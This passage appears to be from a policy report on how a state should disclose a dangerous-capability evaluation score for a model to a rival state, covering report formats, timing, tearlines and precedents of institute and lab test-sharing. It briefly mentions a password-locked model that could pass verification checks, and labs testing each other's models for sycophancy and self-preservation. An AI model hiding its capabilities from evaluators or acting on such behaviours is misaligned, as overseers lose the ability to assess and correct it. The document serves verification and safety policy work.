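State A should therefore be wary of anyone whose main argument for or against disclosing the score is its effect on the race. That argument is even weaker as a reason to share methods or transcripts. In the models of what states know about each other, any calming effect comes from learning how capable a rival is or whether it has slowed down, and State B doesn't need M's scaffold to learn either.

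## Choosing what to hand over, in what form and when

Since the effect on the race is so hard to predict, State A has to choose a package based on how much it helps State B check compliance and how much it reveals about M and State A's methods. The form of a report matters as much as its subject, because two reports on the same test can differ greatly in what they reveal.

### Seven ways to report on M

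The table compares the main forms using the six layers of the result package. The bits measure how much State B learns about general capability. The percentages are the chances of catching a false score, using the same invented figures as earlier.

| Form of report | Layers State B receives | What a verifier gains | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold report ("below 80") | Verdict | A clear claim, with almost no means of checking it | Under 0.2 bits |
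| Score band ("60 to 79") | Verdict and approximate score | The rough size of the margin | About 0.9 bits |
| Exact score ("70") | Verdict and score | The margin, and a 5% chance of catching a false score | About 1.1 bits |
| Delayed report (the score after 12 months) | Verdict and score | A check on earlier claims, too late to stop a violation | About 0.5 bits about State A's current models |
| Method summary (hours, attempts, computing budget, effort curve) | Outline of the method | With the score, a 30% chance | Under a month of know-how |
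| Full method | Method, with clues to the test questions | With the score, a 75% chance | Four months of know-how |
| Test run by State B | Verdict, plus whatever else its staff can see | A 40% chance by itself | Anything from a second verdict to M's transcripts |

Handing over a 20-point band instead of the exact score hides very little. Given a band of 60 to 79, State B would estimate M's capability at 156.5, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Given the exact score of 70, it would make the same estimate, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Most of the remaining error comes from not knowing whether M is unusually good at weapons questions, and rounding the score adds little to it. Even a band of 40 to 79 would cut the standard deviation from 10 to about 6.

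Delaying the release of a score only slowly reduces what it reveals. After 12 months, the uncertain pace of progress adds an error of 7.2 points to State B's projection, but the score still gives State B about 0.5 bits of information, compared with 0.8 after six months. A banned model could do a lot of damage in that year, so a late score can't be the main evidence of compliance, though it can help State B judge whether State A's earlier verdicts were honest.

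The arrangements in the last row reveal very different amounts. If State B's staff sit at a terminal and read M's answers, they leave with the score, the results by task and whatever they remember of the transcripts. They learn much less if a machine marks the answers and displays only the verdict "below 80". That verdict is worth more to State B than State A's own, because State B chose the prompts and the scaffold.

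### When to report

Shevlane and colleagues worry that a company that learns of a competitor's coming improvements will rush out its own product and spend less time on safety. They suggest that competing developers promptly tell each other about unexpected or important alignment problems, describing the training only in outline unless a class of training methods caused the problem. For dangerous capabilities, a developer would report only that a model had crossed a high threshold, until it deployed that model.

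Waiting for deployment makes sense because outsiders can then use the model themselves, so a score tells them little that is new.

The policy needs two changes before rival states could use it. First, State A has to report "below 80" in writing, on a fixed date. M is below the limit, so under the policy State A would say nothing, and State B couldn't tell whether State A had tested M. Second, the agreement needs a latest date for the fuller report, because the policy delays that report until deployment and State A may never release M.

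Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, also makes sensitivity depend on timing. The paper concerns what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies from friendly countries. Thurnherr sorts information into three tiers based on whether a leak could advance capability research or harm national security, and whether the information contains companies' secrets.

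| Tier | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share | Standards for testing and risk management, software for running tests, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Test results shared after deployment, detailed test methods, capability forecasts |
| "High Trust" | Withhold from the network, though perhaps share with a close ally | Test results shared before deployment, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

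The same result therefore moves down a tier when the developer releases the model. Before then, a leak could help the developer's competitors and weaken the country's technological lead. At home, Thurnherr adds, companies that stop trusting an institute may withhold information it can't legally demand.

### What changes when the recipient is a rival

Thurnherr was writing about an allied network, where the main danger is a leak to an outsider. When State A reports to State B, it gives the document directly to a competitor.

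Detailed test methods are worth sharing with allies because they help more institutes run good tests. Sharing them with a rival would be proliferation, so in that case they belong in the most restricted tier, arguably above the score.

Sharing with a rival also has a different purpose. An ally shares results partly to earn goodwill and can leave out whatever seems awkward, but State B needs evidence about M before deployment, which Thurnherr would withhold. State A can't meet that need with the tiers as they stand, but it can follow the paper's advice to split broad categories into finer ones. For example, "results shared before deployment" includes both a one-word verdict and a thousand transcripts, and only the verdict is safe to give a rival.

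The lowest tier can stay almost as it is, because shared standards reveal little and State A and State B need them before any exchange can mean much. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a Chinese expert who also prefers narrow steps. She calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" between China and the United States unrealistic, and suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks. Sharing terminology is harmless, but the technical exchanges would be harmless only if they stopped short of elicitation.

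### Tying protection to closeness to danger

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose a "zoning taxonomy" that, unlike either of those schemes, distinguishes a model that has just acquired a worrying skill from one that is about to cross the limit. They break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills without which the dangerous one is impossible. Their analogy is a thief who can't rob a vault without knowing how to pick locks, and can't pick locks without a steady hand. The skills form a sequence of zones that ends at a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

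Developers would report each precursory skill to a government safety institute when their tests first detected it, before deployment. The institute would guard the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the red line, and could eventually classify it. It would then alert other institutes that could keep the information safe. Pistillo and Stix argue that developers have much less reason to delay reporting until deployment if the institute doesn't compete with them and keeps their reports confidential.

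That argument fails between rivals because State B competes with State A. Under the scheme, State B also has more reason to ask for details as a model nears the limit, and State A has more reason to refuse them. M would have received the same verdict with a score of 20, but at 70 its records already deserve stricter protection.

The paper's most useful idea for State A is the "tearline" version of a secret report, which intelligence agencies use to share the substance without revealing sources or methods. State A could write a full report on M for its own files and a tearline version for State B at the same time. Its negotiators would then have an approved text and would be less likely to improvise an answer about the scaffold.

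### What institutes and companies have exchanged so far

In practice, institutes have stayed close to the safer end of these schemes. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. According to NIST, each institute's own experts ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release and published an overview and a technical report. Running separate tests lets two institutes combine their conclusions without sharing every prompt. Pistillo and Stix note that earlier that year, under a memorandum between the two countries, the British institute had shared its results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute.

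The international network began with less sensitive material. At its first meeting, according to Thurnherr, members agreed to share domestic test results "as appropriate", which lets each member decide how much to give. The US Commerce Department announced that the first joint exercise had tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Anyone could download that model, and none of the subjects was dangerous, so the institutes could compare their methods at almost no risk. A later exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents and included cybersecurity tasks.

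#### The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes them as alignment tests of publicly available systems. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviors including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

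Both companies kept their unreleased models out of the exercise. The choice of subject also fits Shevlane and colleagues' suggestion that competing developers rely more on alignment results when reporting to each other, because dangerous-capability scores reveal more about a model's overall strength. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that rivals would exchange weapons-uplift results.

A dispute over access overlapped with the joint exercise. Wired reported at the start of that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, and an OpenAI co-founder later said the dispute had nothing to do with the exercise. Even so, a company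 that sees a rival's queries may struggle to tell whether the rival is testing the model or studying it as a competitor, and State A would have the same trouble with State B's testers.

#### The agreement that nearly happened in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. 华尔街见闻's summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for weaknesses and potential dangers. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary software interface, but not to unreleased models. Each promised not to keep the other's data.

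Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, likewise say that the companies "nearly agreed" to test each other's public models. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's account that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan speculates that trade secrets, distillation and legal liability stood in the way.

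Secrecy seems the least convincing of these explanations, since paying customers could already use the models. The promise not to keep data would have eased some of the worry about distillation. Liability is a more interesting explanation. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk's view that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. State A could face a diplomatic version of this problem. If State B's testers recorded, even mistakenly, that M was over the limit, State A would have to answer a written accusation. The two states should therefore agree before any testing how to settle disputed results.

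#### Outside testers on a company's premises

In November 2026, OpenAI brought in assessors from four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that include a secure environment on site, a way of resolving disputes, discussions with employees, cooling-off periods and time limits on disclosure before publication. State A and State B would need rules on most of the same subjects if State B's testers came to examine M. But OpenAI's assessors don't work for a rival, and a cooling-off period couldn't stop State B's engineers from using what they remembered.

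Outside testing can also leave it unclear whether a model's final safeguards work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. If this can happen to a friendly institute with long experience, State B should check which version of M it is testing.

Industry may eventually set some of the reporting formats itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could save each company from inventing its own report format, but a rival state would have no reason to treat three American companies as neutral.

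### A package for M

State A's package must give State B at least a 50% chance of catching a false result and no more than two months of know-how, the two conditions from the earlier calculation. The following package barely meets both.

| Timing | What State A provides |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days of the test | The verdict "below 80", a digital fingerprint of the tested version, the answer format, the number of attempts per task, and broad ranges for working hours and computing budget |
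| At the same time | The gain from the last doubling of effort, which was 3 points |
| Within 90 days | A retest at State A's site with State B's scaffold, releasing only whether M stayed below 80 |
| When State A releases M, or after 12 months if it hasn't | The score of 70 |
| Never | The score of 52, the scores by task, the scaffold, the fine-tuning data, the reward design and the transcripts |

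The test questions stay with the body that keeps them secret. M stays in State A's data centre for the retest because no protected hardware is yet trusted enough to hold its weights elsewhere. State A checks State B's scaffold for spying code before running it. A device that both states have inspected takes the fingerprint.

State B receives the 3-point gain instead of the full effort curve. This tells it that extra work had almost stopped helping, but not where M started or finished.

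This coarser evidence costs some assurance. Suppose the effort summary now has a 25% chance of exposing a false result, down from 30%. The retest has a 35% chance, down from 40%, because State B will never see a suspicious score such as 78. Together they give

1 − 0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 0.51, or 51%.

That is barely enough, and the inputs are guesses. An official who doubts them should add the exact score, which would restore the original 58% but also tell State B that it is probably about five months behind. It would be sensible to offer the verdict first and concede the score only if State B finds the evidence too weak.

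After seeing the verdict, State B thinks M is slightly more likely to be behind State B's best model than ahead of it, and the retest barely changes this. Knowing the hours, attempts and budget saves State B's engineers less than a month of work.

**What doubt remains.** State B originally saw an 11% chance that M was at or over the limit. In the worst case, where State A would always try to hide a violation, the package reduces this to

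(0.11 × 0.49) / (0.11 × 0.49 + 0.89) ≈ 0.06, or about 6%.

The figure doesn't cover a password-locked M, which could pass both checks, or a stronger model that State A has never declared.

The delayed score gives State B one more check. Once State A has released M, State B can measure M's general ability and judge whether a score of 70 was plausible. A large mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, because M could be weak on weapons questions for innocent reasons, but a series of mismatches that all made State A's models look less dangerous would be much harder to explain that way.

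### What would change the choice

If M had scored 78, it would be only 1.2 capability points below the limit. Its testers gained 7.7 points from elicitation, so one missed technique could close the gap. With 100 questions, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 70 to 86, so even State A couldn't be confident that M complied. State A should treat the model as over the limit until it has tested further.

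**A score over the limit.** If M had scored 85, State A would have to report the crossing promptly, and State B would conclude that M was ahead of its own best model however the report was worded. State A should withhold the details, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, but say what it has done about M, such as restricting access or halting work on it, because a warning is of little use to State B if it can't tell whether anyone is responding.

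If the model had already been released, State A could hand over the exact score at once, but it would need to protect the method and the transcripts as much as before.

The package depends heavily on State B's skill at elicitation. If State B had a weak testing team whose retest had only a 10% chance of exposing a false result, the combined chance of exposing one would drop to about 33%. The states would then need to strengthen the evidence in another way, such as by having a neutral custodian examine the full method or by using a technical information barrier that releases only agreed conclusions.

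If State A has specific evidence that State B's engineers already use similar scaffolds, State A loses less by sharing its own. Sharing them would make a false score much easier to detect.

If a private company built M, it may object to what State A plans to hand over, and its engineers may know better than officials which details are valuable. State A should agree on the contents of the package with the company before testing. If the company learns only afterwards that information about its unreleased model is in a diplomatic file, it may share less next time, as Thurnherr fears.

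### Mistakes that give away more than intended

Officials trying to be helpful can easily reveal the elicitation gain. Reporting that M "rose from 52 to 70 after extensive work" may reassure readers, but it also reveals the 18-point gain, as would publishing the full effort curve. Officials could support the claim of serious effort almost as well by reporting a single gain from late in the work, without the scores before and after it.

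A rival can use threshold reports to estimate how fast a state's models are improving. Suppose the agreement had a warning threshold at 60 as well as the limit at 80, and State A reported every quarter. One of its models first passed 60 in January's report, and another first passed 80 in October's. Those thresholds are 9.8 points apart on the capability scale, so State A seems to be improving by about 1.1 points a month. Because the reports are quarterly, the real crossings could have been anywhere from 6 to 12 months apart, which gives a pace between 0.8 and 1.6 points a month. If State A had reported each crossing on the day it happened, State B could have estimated the pace much more closely. More thresholds would make the estimate more precise still, which is a drawback of using many zones with a rival.

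Small bands are a problem for the same reason. A single report reveals most of the score, and a later move from "60 to 69" to "70 to 79" reveals progress that a verdict would have hidden. The number of points in a band is a poor guide to how much it conceals, so an official choosing one should work out what State B's estimate would be after reading it, as in the 20-point example.

A rival can also work out a withheld result by subtraction. Suppose State A publishes M's total of 70 and its results for biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear tasks (20, 15 and 10), but withholds the cyber result as too sensitive. State B can easily calculate that it is 25. Someone should try this kind of arithmetic on every draft, using the draft itself, earlier reports and anything State A has told its allies.

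Headings left in a redacted document can reveal what was removed. If State A sends a method summary with a blacked-out page under the heading "Fine-tuning on laboratory procedures", State B learns from the heading which approach to try. A tearline version written as a separate document avoids this because it has no blacked-out sections.
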